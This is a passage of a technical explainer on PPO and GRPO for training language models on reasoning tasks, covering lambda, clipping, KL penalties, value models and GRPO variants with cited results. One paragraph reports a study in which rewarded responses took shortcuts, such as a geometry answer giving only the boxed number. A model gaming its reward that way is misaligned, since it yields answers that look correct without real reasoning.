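| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the middle row, for instance, $0.3 + 0.95 \times 0.2 = 0.49$.

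### What λ trades off

At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the final reward minus $V(s_t)$, so the value model only supplies a baseline. Because this baseline depends on the tokens before $y_t$ but not on $y_t$, its errors can add noise to the policy gradient but cannot bias it. At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage depends almost entirely on the value model, which reduces noise, but errors in the model's predictions can bias the gradient.

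Suppose a token lowers the true chance of success from 0.7 to 0.3, but the response still earns the reward of 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the token gets an advantage of $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$, so the update makes a bad token more probable. This error averages out over many responses. 30% of continuations succeed and give 0.3, while 70% fail and give −0.7, for an average of −0.4. At $\lambda = 0$ a perfect value model gives −0.4 every time. But if the value model wrongly predicts 0.9 after the token, $\lambda = 0$ gives 0.2 every time, and sampling more responses doesn't correct the error.

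### Why long responses need a λ near 1

A common default, $\lambda = 0.95$, comes from work on simulated robots and video games. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *VAPO* that, in long responses, this value leaves early tokens with almost no direct signal from the verifier's reward. The reward is part of the last TD error, which has a weight of only $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$ for a token 100 steps earlier. Tokens further back depend on the value model's predictions instead.

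The same decay can affect the value model's training. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, note that PPO normally computes the value model's targets with the same $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the value model learns partly from its own earlier predictions, and the reward barely affects the targets at early tokens. They therefore used $\lambda = 1$ for the value model's targets and a separate $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages.

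Teams disagree about the best $\lambda$ for the policy. Yuan and colleagues kept the value model's $\lambda$ at 1 and varied the policy's. Accuracy on AIME problems was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that training was faster and more stable with $\lambda = 1$ than with 0.95. Batch size may explain part of the difference, because Hu and colleagues averaged each policy update over 8,192 responses, which removes much of the noise that a lower $\lambda$ is meant to reduce.

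VAPO makes the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the response length $l$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05.$$

This gives $\lambda = 0.98$ for a 1,000-token response and $0.998$ for a 10,000-token response. The weights $\lambda^l$ then decay over about 5% of the response, whatever its length. The first token still gets almost no direct signal from the reward, so VAPO relies on a well-trained value model for most of the response.

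### The probability ratio and clipping

Sampling long responses is expensive, so PPO can use each batch for several updates. After the first update, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO tracks the change with the probability ratio

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

A token whose probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.25 has a ratio of 1.25. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed maximising the average over all tokens of

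$$\min\Big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\Big).$$

The first term, $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$, increases when the policy raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages or lowers that of tokens with negative ones. At $\rho_t = 1$, its gradient is the ordinary policy gradient weighted by $\hat{A}_t$. In the second term, the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer limit. The minimum selects the less favourable of the two terms.

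With the usual $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. There are four cases outside them:

| Advantage | Ratio | First term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 | No further push upwards |
| +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | Still pushed upwards |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.40 | −0.40 | No further push downwards |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.75 | −0.60 | −0.75 | Still pushed downwards |

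The gain stops growing once the ratio exceeds 1.2 for a positive advantage, or falls below 0.8 for a negative one. If the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the gradient can still correct it. The ratio can still move past these thresholds after clipping, because all tokens share the same parameters and updates for other tokens can push it further.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Reusing the data without any limit scored −0.39, while clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82. The best of several KL penalties scored 0.74, but these penalties limited how far each update moved the policy from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, not its total drift from a fixed reference model.

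Clipping matters only if a batch is used for more than one update. Hu and colleagues updated the policy once per batch, so the ratio was always 1 when they computed a gradient, and clipping had no effect. Lambert and colleagues used each batch several times. They turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it could make token probabilities differ between sampling and training and push ratios outside the clipping range before the first update.

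### Where the KL penalty enters

PPO usually includes the KL penalty in the reward, by charging each token for its deviation from the reference model:

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{at the last token,} \\ 0 & \text{before it.} \end{cases}$$

The log-ratio is one of several KL estimators, which differ in bias. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the log-ratios for the three tokens of the coin answer are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6. The KL penalties are then 0.04, 0.02 and 0.06. Subtracting them from the original token rewards of 0, 0 and 1 gives −0.04, −0.02 and 0.94. These rewards add up to 0.88 from the first token onwards and 0.92 from the second onwards, and the last is 0.94. With the same predicted values and $\lambda = 1$, the advantages fall from 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.48, 0.42 and 0.14.

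A token's advantage therefore includes the KL penalties on later tokens as well as its own. The value model's targets include them too, so it learns to predict the reward minus the penalties still to come. If it predicts those penalties badly, they add to the error in the advantages.

The per-token KL penalties also add up as a response gets longer. With $\beta = 0.05$ and an average log-ratio of 0.01 per token, the total penalty is 0.05 for a response of 100 tokens and 0.5 for one of 1,000. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as a reason to avoid PPO's form of the penalty, which may discourage the long reasoning that training is supposed to develop. GRPO instead puts a KL term directly into the loss, separate from the advantages.

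### The Tülu 3 settings

Lambert and colleagues trained Tülu 3 with PPO and published the settings. The 70-billion-parameter model's value is in brackets where it differs from the 8-billion model's.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Discount factor $\gamma$ | 1.0 |
| GAE parameter $\lambda$ | 0.95 |
| Clipping limit $\varepsilon$ | 0.2 |
| Weight of the value model's loss | 0.1 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 |
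| Responses per batch | 224 (640) |
| Total responses | 100,000 (400,000) |
| Longest response | 2,048 tokens |
| Learning rate | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ ($1 \times 10^{-7}$) |
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0.05 (0.07 or 0.7; the report gives both) |

They also rescaled the advantages to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The final run of the 8-billion-parameter model took 65 hours on eight GPUs.

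On GSM8K, the team compared starting the value model from a general reward model, trained on public preference data, with starting it from the same language model as the policy. They tested each option at six values of $\beta$. Starting from the reward model gave the highest GSM8K score and better average scores across the other benchmarks.

Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, blame this choice for PPO's failure on long reasoning. A reward model learns to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones lower scores. If it serves as the value model, its predictions rise as the response gets longer, whether or not the reasoning improves. Each rise produces a positive TD error, and early tokens accumulate more of these errors than late ones. In their experiments, the policy's responses became much shorter at the start of training, and its accuracy fell.

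The two findings are compatible. Tülu 3's responses were limited to 2,048 tokens, while Yuan and colleagues allowed contexts of 8,000 or 16,000. Yuan and colleagues also used a remedy that Lambert and colleagues had not compared. Before training the policy, they froze it and trained the value model on the rewards of the policy's responses. When they varied the length of this pretraining, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150.

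### How PPO compares with GRPO

GRPO has no value model and gives all tokens in a response the same advantage, based on how the response's reward compares with those of other responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* compares PPO and GRPO on MATH problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active per token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with $\lambda = 0.95$ but came close with $\lambda = 1$. DeepSeek still preferred GRPO because PPO needs more tuning and requires a value model that is usually about as large as the policy. Its researchers also doubt that a value model can predict the outcome of long reasoning well, since the policy may later revise or contradict what it has written.

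Several teams have trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and tested it on the 2024 AIME:

| Recipe | Value model? | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO, as run for VAPO | Yes | 5 |
| GRPO, as run by Yuan and colleagues | No | 38.9 |
| GRPO, as run by DeepSeek | No | 47.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Yes | 48.1 |
| Yuan and colleagues' corrected PPO | Yes | 48.8 |
| DAPO, a variant of GRPO | No | 50 |
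| VAPO | Yes | 60 |

Plain PPO scored 5%, while Open-Reasoner-Zero, which also describes its method as plain PPO, scored 48.1%. The 5% recipe used $\lambda = 0.95$ and a value model that started from a reward model. Open-Reasoner-Zero used $\lambda = 1$ and a value model that started from the base language model with a random last layer. The data and batches also differed, but the gap suggests that PPO's early failures on long reasoning came largely from default settings carried over from other tasks.

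Open-Reasoner-Zero beats DeepSeek's GRPO-trained Qwen model by only about one point, but Hu and colleagues stress that it needed a tenth of the training steps. However, they used 8,192 responses per step, while DeepSeek used 512 to train R1-Zero. If DeepSeek also used 512 for the Qwen model, PPO did not need fewer responses.

Yuan and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO more directly by running both in the same setup. Their corrected PPO beat GRPO by almost ten points on AIME, but the two scored within a point of each other on graduate-level science questions and competitive programming.

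VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO is harder to attribute to the value model, because VAPO changes seven things at once. When Yue and colleagues removed each change in turn, accuracy fell from 60% to 11% without pretraining for the value model, to 33% without separate $\lambda$ values, and to 45% without the length-dependent $\lambda$. These results show that a value model needs careful setup, but they don't show that using one is better than going without. Removing an extra loss term that makes the policy imitate its own correct answers lowered accuracy by six points, and GRPO could use that term too.

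### How good are the value models?

Token-level credit is PPO's main theoretical advantage over GRPO, but it depends on a value model that can distinguish good steps from bad ones. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing a standard value model's predictions with success rates they measured by completing partial solutions. Between successive points in a response, the model correctly predicted whether the success rate would rise or fall 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% late in training, no better than guessing. This helps explain why $\lambda = 1$, which uses the predictions only as a baseline, often works well.

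Their remedy uses the way probabilities change with new evidence. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} - \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} = \log\frac{P(y_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{P(y_t \mid s_t, R=0)}.$$

If the value is 0.4 and the next token is twice as common in successful continuations as in failed ones, the odds of success double from 2:3 to 4:3 and the value rises to 0.57. Wang and colleagues' value model outputs one such change per token and adds them up. It raised mathematics scores over standard PPO by 7.0 points for a 4-billion-parameter policy and 8.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. But in a test with a fixed policy, it predicted the direction of change correctly only 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard value model with the same loss. Noise in the measured success rates hides some of this improvement, but it is unclear whether better credit assignment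 explains such large gains in mathematics scores.

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that judging a partial solution takes more computation than a network can do in a single pass. They trained standard value models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy. The larger models were hardly more accurate, and results varied sharply between repeated runs. They instead use a language model that reasons in writing about the partial solution before rating its chance of success from 0 to 10. It was more accurate and led to better policies than standard PPO or GRPO-style methods, but it must generate text for every segment it judges.

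*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) instead attributes PPO's instability on long reasoning to how training recipes update the policy, and reports less instability when each update is small and has low variance. This doesn't contradict Shan and colleagues' measurements, since training can be stable with an inaccurate value model.

Two other methods from 2026 avoid a token-level value model. *VIMPO* (Song and Zhao, 2026) derives the values from the policy itself and reports better results than GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks. *SPPO* (2026) treats the whole response as a single action and trains a value model to supply one baseline for it. It matched GRPO's best performance while training 5.9 times as fast, but it does not assign credit to individual tokens, which is the purpose of PPO's value model.

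## How does GRPO do without a value model?

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt from the policy and uses their average reward as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO to avoid PPO's value model, which takes a lot of memory and computation and is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token receives a reward.

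### The algorithm

For each prompt $x$ in a batch, GRPO takes six steps:

1. Sample a group of $G$ responses, $y_1, \dots, y_G$, from the current policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$.
2. Score each response, which gives the rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$.
3. Standardise the rewards within the group, using their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$: $\hat{A}_i = (R_i - \mu)/\sigma$.
4. Give every token of response $i$ the same advantage, $\hat{A}_i$.
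5. Apply PPO's clipped objective to each token, then average over the tokens of each response and over the group.
6. Subtract a KL term, weighted by $\beta$, at each token.

The last two steps give the objective, which is an average over the $|y_i|$ tokens of each response and then over the $G$ responses. For token $t$ of response $i$, the quantity averaged is

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\,(u_{i,t} - \log u_{i,t} - 1).$$

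Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, as in PPO, and $u_{i,t}$ is its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the new policy. The expression $u - \log u - 1$ is the KL estimator K3, which is zero when the reference model and the new policy give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. After one or more updates, the new policy becomes $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and samples the next batch.

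Step 4 gives up assigning credit to individual tokens. If a response starts with a correct step and then makes an error that leads to a wrong answer, both steps get the same negative advantage. GRPO relies on averaging to correct this. A useful step appears more often in accepted responses than in rejected ones, so its probability should rise over many groups.

Shao and colleagues scored the responses with a learned reward model. DeepSeek later used GRPO with rule-based rewards to train R1-Zero, and changed most of the settings:

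| Setting | DeepSeekMath | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Learned reward model | Fixed rules |
| Responses per prompt | 64 | 16 |
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Learning rate | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Longest response (tokens) | 1,024 | 32,768, later 65,536 |

Training on about 144,000 questions raised the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also improved from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese test whose questions were not in the training data. Shao and colleagues updated the policy only once per batch, so clipping had no effect.

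*DeepSeek-R1* reports an unusually high $\varepsilon$ of 10 for R1's first reinforcement learning stage, which let a token's ratio rise to 11 before clipping took effect. According to the paper, a low limit cuts off the gradient for many tokens, while a high one can make training unstable. DeepSeek also made the unusual choice of replacing the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the KL term limited only the drift since the last replacement.

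### Advantages under a binary reward

Suppose the verifier accepts $k$ of the $G$ responses and gives them a reward of 1, and gives the others 0. The group's pass rate is $\hat{p} = k/G$, which is also its mean reward. Accepted responses lie $1-\hat{p}$ above the mean and rejected ones $\hat{p}$ below it, so the variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \hat{p}(1-\hat{p})^2 + (1-\hat{p})\hat{p}^2 = \hat{p}(1-\hat{p}).$$

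Dividing each deviation by $\sigma$ gives the two advantages that Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{accepted}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\hat{p}}{\hat{p}}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{rejected}} = -\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}}}.$$

In a group of eight with two accepted responses, $\hat{p} = 0.25$ and $\sigma = 0.433$. Each accepted response gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$, and each rejected one gets $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. The table divides by $G$ when computing the standard deviation, but some formulas divide by $G-1$, which changes these values to 1.62 and −0.54.

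| Accepted out of 8 | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected | $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

The only success in a group of eight responses gets seven times the advantage of each success in a group of eight with one failure. Larger groups widen the range of possible advantages, and a single success among 64 responses gets an advantage of 7.9.

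The update for the whole prompt behaves differently. Let $s_i$ be the gradient of response $i$'s log-probability, $\bar{s}_+$ its average over the accepted responses and $\bar{s}_-$ its average over the rejected ones. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that, without the KL term and the division by response length, the first update on a prompt, which averages $\hat{A}_i s_i$ over the group, is exactly

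$$\sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-).$$

The factor $\sigma$ is largest when half the responses in a group succeed. If the difference $\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-$ is about the same size for both, a prompt the policy rarely solves therefore contributes less to the batch update than one it solves half the time, even though each rare success gets a large weight.

A strong push toward a rare success is harmful if the response didn't really solve the problem. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this by training a policy on one problem at a time. The base model had failed ten of these problems in all eight attempts. Training on some of the ten improved accuracy on other problems, but training on many of the others sharply reduced it, sometimes below the base model's level. The rewarded responses to the harmful problems often took shortcuts. One response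 to a geometry problem gave only the correct boxed answer, 40, with no reasoning.

### Groups without signal

If all the rewards in a group are equal, for example because every response is correct or every response is wrong, each reward's deviation from the mean is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. The advantages are then all zero, so the group provides no training signal about the task and only the KL term still acts on the policy.

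If the policy's pass rate on a prompt is $p$, a group has no signal with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a group of eight, this is under 1% at $p = 0.5$ but 66% at $p = 0.05$. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems for which the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts was available:

| Group size | Groups without signal (%) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 59 |
| 8 | 44 |
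| 16 | 32 |
| 32 | 23 |
| 64 | 17 |

Larger groups help with problems that the policy sometimes solves. But Llama-3.1-8B solved 7.2% of the problems on all 64 attempts and 4.0% on none, and larger groups would help little with those. The share of groups without signal changes during training. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, each with its own one-parameter policy, this share rose towards 100% as the policies mastered their prompts.

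Adding artificial responses with a reward of 0 can produce a signal from an all-correct group. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) derives the effect on the advantages, using the standard deviation with $G-1$ in the denominator. One artificial zero gives each of eight correct responses an advantage of 0.33, and eight zeros give each 0.97. More zeros raise the advantage without limit, but the paper reports that larger advantages do not lead to better performance. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups without signal and replaces them with newly sampled ones.

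### The scale of the reward

Multiplying every reward in a group by 10 also multiplies their deviations from the mean and their standard deviation by 10, so GRPO's advantages stay the same. In PPO, $\beta$ must also be multiplied by 10 to keep the same balance between the reward and the KL penalty. In GRPO, the same change to $\beta$ would make the KL term ten times as strong relative to the advantages.

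The strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward also varies between prompts, because GRPO divides the reward by $\sigma$ but not the KL term. The balance is the same as if GRPO kept the original reward and multiplied $\beta$ by $\sigma$. With $\beta = 0.04$ and rewards of 1 and 0, the equivalent coefficient is 0.020 for a group of eight responses with four successes and 0.013 for a group of eight with one success. The penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the reward, on prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves.

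Adding a constant to every reward in a group doesn't change the advantages either, so a format reward that all eight responses earn has no effect. But suppose all eight answers are wrong and only four responses follow the required format. Those four get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same as if four answers had been right and four wrong. On prompts the policy cannot solve, the format reward can therefore determine the entire reward-based update.

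### Tiny differences between soft rewards

With a binary reward, $\sigma$ stays within a narrow range. In groups of eight with both accepted and rejected responses, it lies between 0.33 and 0.50. Soft rewards have no such lower limit. Suppose a verifier gives two responses a score of 0.71 and the other six a score of 0.70. The mean is 0.7025 and the standard deviation 0.00433, so the advantages are

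$$\frac{0.71 - 0.7025}{0.00433} = 1.73 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.70 - 0.7025}{0.00433} = -0.58.$$

These are the advantages that a group with two right and six wrong answers would get. If the difference of 0.01 is noise in the verifier's scores, GRPO trains on that noise as strongly as it would on the difference between right and wrong answers. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result about the standardised gradient. Other things being equal, the lower bound on its error doubles when the variance of the reward halves.

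*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found, in an experiment with a learned reward model, that removing the division by $\sigma$ raised an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following general instructions, from 57.0% to 61.2%. The division made little difference for mathematics with binary rewards.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives a more extreme case. Its policy recommends lists of items, and the soft reward depends on how many people named the recommended item. With 40 people, an item named by one person could earn the same advantage as an item named by all 40, a 40-fold amplification that the paper calls a worst case. One training run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps, with the KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47. Another run, with a different model and a length control, stayed stable.

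### GRPO as a contrast between right and wrong

Mroueh describes GRPO with binary rewards as a contrastive loss, an objective that makes some examples more probable and others less so. The two advantages act as weights, and each accepted response has a larger weight than each rejected one when the pass rate is below one half, and a smaller one when it is above. But the total weight on each side is always equal. In the group with two successes, $2 \times 1.73$ equals $6 \times 0.58$, apart from rounding.

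*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) extends this interpretation to the clipped objective. It scores each response by the average of its clipped token ratios and shows that GRPO maximises the gap between the average scores of accepted and rejected responses, multiplied by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The paper identifies two weaknesses in this objective.

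One weakness is that the score measures how much a response's probability has changed, not how high it is. Suppose an accepted one-token response rises in probability from 0.001 to 0.0012, while a rejected one falls from 0.10 to 0.09. Their ratios of new to old probability are 1.2 and 0.9, so the gap between the ratios has grown from 0 to 0.3, but the rejected response is still 75 times as probable as the accepted one. The other weakness is that all rejected responses in a group have the same weight, even those the policy is especially likely to repeat.

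The paper's alternative, ConSPO, scores responses by their log-probability and puts more weight on wrong responses that have a higher probability. On seven mathematics benchmarks, it averaged 44.4%, compared with 40.0% for GRPO and 33.5% before training. ConSPO also adds a margin that grows during training, so the result does not show how much either weakness lowers GRPO's score.

Under the contrastive reading, a group needs only one accepted and one rejected response, so *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reduces the group to two. If the verifier accepts one response and rejects the other, the accepted one gets an advantage of +1 and the rejected one gets −1. Otherwise both get 0. If the true pass rate is $p$, an accepted response has a rejected partner with probability $1-p$, so its average advantage is $1-p$. A rejected response averages $-p$. These averages equal the reward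 minus the true pass rate, without the division by the standard deviation.

Across five mathematics benchmarks, training with groups of two responses kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16 while using 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the training time. The drop in performance varied by benchmark. After training on one dataset, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 77.4% on MATH-500 with either group size, but on AMC 2023, a competition test, it scored 64.8% with groups of two and 69.7% with groups of 16.

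Wu and colleagues argue that small groups can work even for hard prompts, where successes are rare, because what matters is the total number of responses over the whole of training. At a pass rate of 5%, a group of 16 has a 56% chance of containing both a success and a failure. Eight groups of two have a 55% chance of producing at least one pair with both, even if the policy does not improve in between. But this argument assumes equal numbers of responses, and in their main experiment the groups of two had only an eighth as many.

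### The gradient as an average over pairs

A baseline should not depend on the response whose reward it adjusts, but the group mean includes that response's own reward. This turns out to be harmless. If $b_i$ is the mean reward of the other $G-1$ responses, then

$$R_i - \mu = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i).$$

Using the full group mean therefore only shrinks the update by a constant factor, 7/8 for a group of eight. Dividing by $\sigma$ has a larger effect because it changes how much weight different prompts receive.

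Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analyse the version with $b_i$ as the baseline and no division by $\sigma$. With $s_i$ again standing for the gradient of response $i$'s log-probability, they show that the group's gradient estimate is the average of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(s_i - s_j)(R_i - R_j)$$

over all pairs of responses. Statisticians call such an average over pairs a U-statistic. With a binary reward, a pair contributes only if one response is accepted and the other rejected. A group of eight with two successes has 28 pairs, 12 of which contribute.

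The theory of U-statistics gives the size of the error in this estimate. Zhou and colleagues compare GRPO with an ideal algorithm that uses the true expected reward for each prompt as its baseline. Their errors differ only by a term that shrinks as $1/G^2$. In a test with 500 arithmetic questions and small models, GRPO's error was close to the ideal algorithm's at $G = 8$ and almost indistinguishable from it at 32 or 64. REINFORCE without a baseline had the largest error at every group size.

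GRPO can do without a value model as a baseline for whole responses because even a perfect one would barely improve on the group mean. But this result doesn't apply to a value model that could identify which tokens helped, because the ideal algorithm's baseline depends only on the prompt.

The analysis also implies a best group size when the number of responses per update is fixed. If $N$ responses are divided among $N/G$ prompts, the error is proportional to

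$$c_1 G + c_2 + \frac{c_3}{G}.$$

The constant $c_1$ reflects how much the gradient varies between prompts. Larger groups allow fewer prompts, so this part of the error grows with $G$. The last term is the error from estimating the baseline from a small group. The sum is smallest at $G^* = \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$, which depends on the model and the data but not on $N$.

Zhou and colleagues tested this prediction with group sizes from 4 to 128. On GSM8K, with 1,024 responses per update, groups of 32 did best at every checkpoint except the earliest, though most differences were not statistically significant over five runs. On MATH, with one run per setting, the best group size was 64 at 1,024 and 2,048 responses per update, and 128 at 4,096. The shift to 128 may be due to chance, since the best and worst group sizes differed by less than one percentage point at 4,096 responses.

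Bay and Yearick recommend a group size that depends on the prompt's difficulty. They calculate how large a group must be for the average update on a prompt to reach 95% of its size in a very large group. This takes 11 responses at a pass rate of 50%, 36 at 10% and 69 at 5%. The calculation does not account for the prompts that a larger group displaces from the batch, and this displacement is what limits $G$ in Zhou and colleagues' analysis. Since accuracy in their experiments varied little with group size, the compute needed for sampling and the share of groups without signal may be better guides to choosing $G$ than a theoretical optimum.

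## Which parts of GRPO have been changed, and why?

Most variants of GRPO keep the group mean as the baseline. They change the two divisions in the objective, the clipping, the choice of prompts or the probability ratio, and many also drop the KL term.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that dividing by $\sigma$ gives too much weight to very easy and very hard prompts. This seems to contradict the earlier result that prompts solved half the time contribute most to a GRPO update. But Liu and colleagues compare GRPO with the exact gradient of the pass rate, which is $p(1-p)(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$ for a prompt with pass rate $p$. GRPO's update in large groups is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$, so it multiplies the exact gradient by

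$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

The factor $1/\sigma$ is 2 at a pass rate of 50%, 4.6 at 5% and 10 at 1%. Liu and colleagues' variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by $\sigma$.

The extra weight may not be a flaw. Bay and Yearick show that GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts, where $p$ is the policy's success rate on a prompt, while Dr. GRPO maximises the average of $p$. Both averages are highest when the policy solves every prompt, but a rise in $p$ from 1% to 5% adds about three times as much to GRPO's objective as a rise from 50% to 54%. Some researchers want even more weight on hard prompts, and *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) amplifies the advantages for those prompts.

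*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) identifies an error that remains with or without the division. On hard prompts, the groups that provide a signal tend to have pass rates above the true one. When the true pass rate is 5%, groups of eight that provide a signal have an average pass rate of 15%. An accepted response in these groups gets an average advantage of 0.85 before any division, compared with 0.95 if the baseline were the true pass rate.

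Dividing by the standard deviation seems to matter little when rewards are binary. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tried dividing by the group's standard deviation, by the whole batch's, and by neither. All three performed similarly. The case for leaving out the division is stronger with soft rewards, where it can magnify noise. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) omits it for this reason.

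### Dividing by response length

GRPO averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over the group. Suppose two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, both have an advantage of −1. Each token in the short answer gets a weight of $-1/100 = -0.01$, and each token in the long one gets $-1/1{,}000 = -0.001$. If both contain the same mistaken step, the update discourages it ten times as strongly in the short answer. Training therefore favours long wrong answers over short ones. Right answers have positive advantages, so among them training favours short ones.

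Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of the response length. With a constant of 1,000, every token in both wrong answers gets a weight of −0.001. The total weight is −0.1 for the short answer and −1 for the long one, whereas GRPO gives each a total of −1.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter, with similar accuracy. These results suggest that GRPO's division by response length causes part of the growth in length that is often taken as a sign that a policy is learning to reason. Five open-source implementations of PPO, including Open-Reasoner-Zero's, also divide by response length, although PPO's own objective doesn't.

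*RL in Name Only?* (2025) found related evidence with a supervised method, where training on both right and wrong responses produced longer outputs than training on right ones alone.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, divides the summed loss by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token counts equally. It made this change because very long responses often contained gibberish and repetition, which GRPO's averaging penalised too weakly.

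### Clipping holds back rare tokens

With PPO's usual clipping at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the incentive to raise a token's probability stops once it has grown by 20%. That limit is 0.012 for a token that started at 0.01, but 1.08 for one that started at 0.9, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore restricts increases for unlikely tokens but not for likely ones. The DAPO paper links this to a rapid fall in entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible tokens. As entropy fell, the responses in some groups became nearly identical.

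DAPO raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28. The rare token's probability can now rise to 0.0128 in one batch, instead of 0.012. If ten batches in a row each moved the token exactly to its limit, its probability would rise to 0.118 instead of 0.062. DAPO leaves the lower limit at 0.8 because reducing it would let training push some tokens' probabilities to zero.

### Wasted groups and DAPO's results

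DAPO's dynamic sampling replaces groups that give no training signal with newly sampled ones, which can take a lot of compute. At a pass rate of 5%, the policy must generate about three groups of eight answers for each group kept.

DAPO also changes how training treats responses that reach the length limit. The researchers first left these responses out of the loss, then added a penalty that grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at the limit of 20,480. The table shows accuracy on the 2024 AIME as they added each change to GRPO, starting from Qwen2.5-32B.

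| Recipe | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + leaving out responses that reach the limit | 36 |
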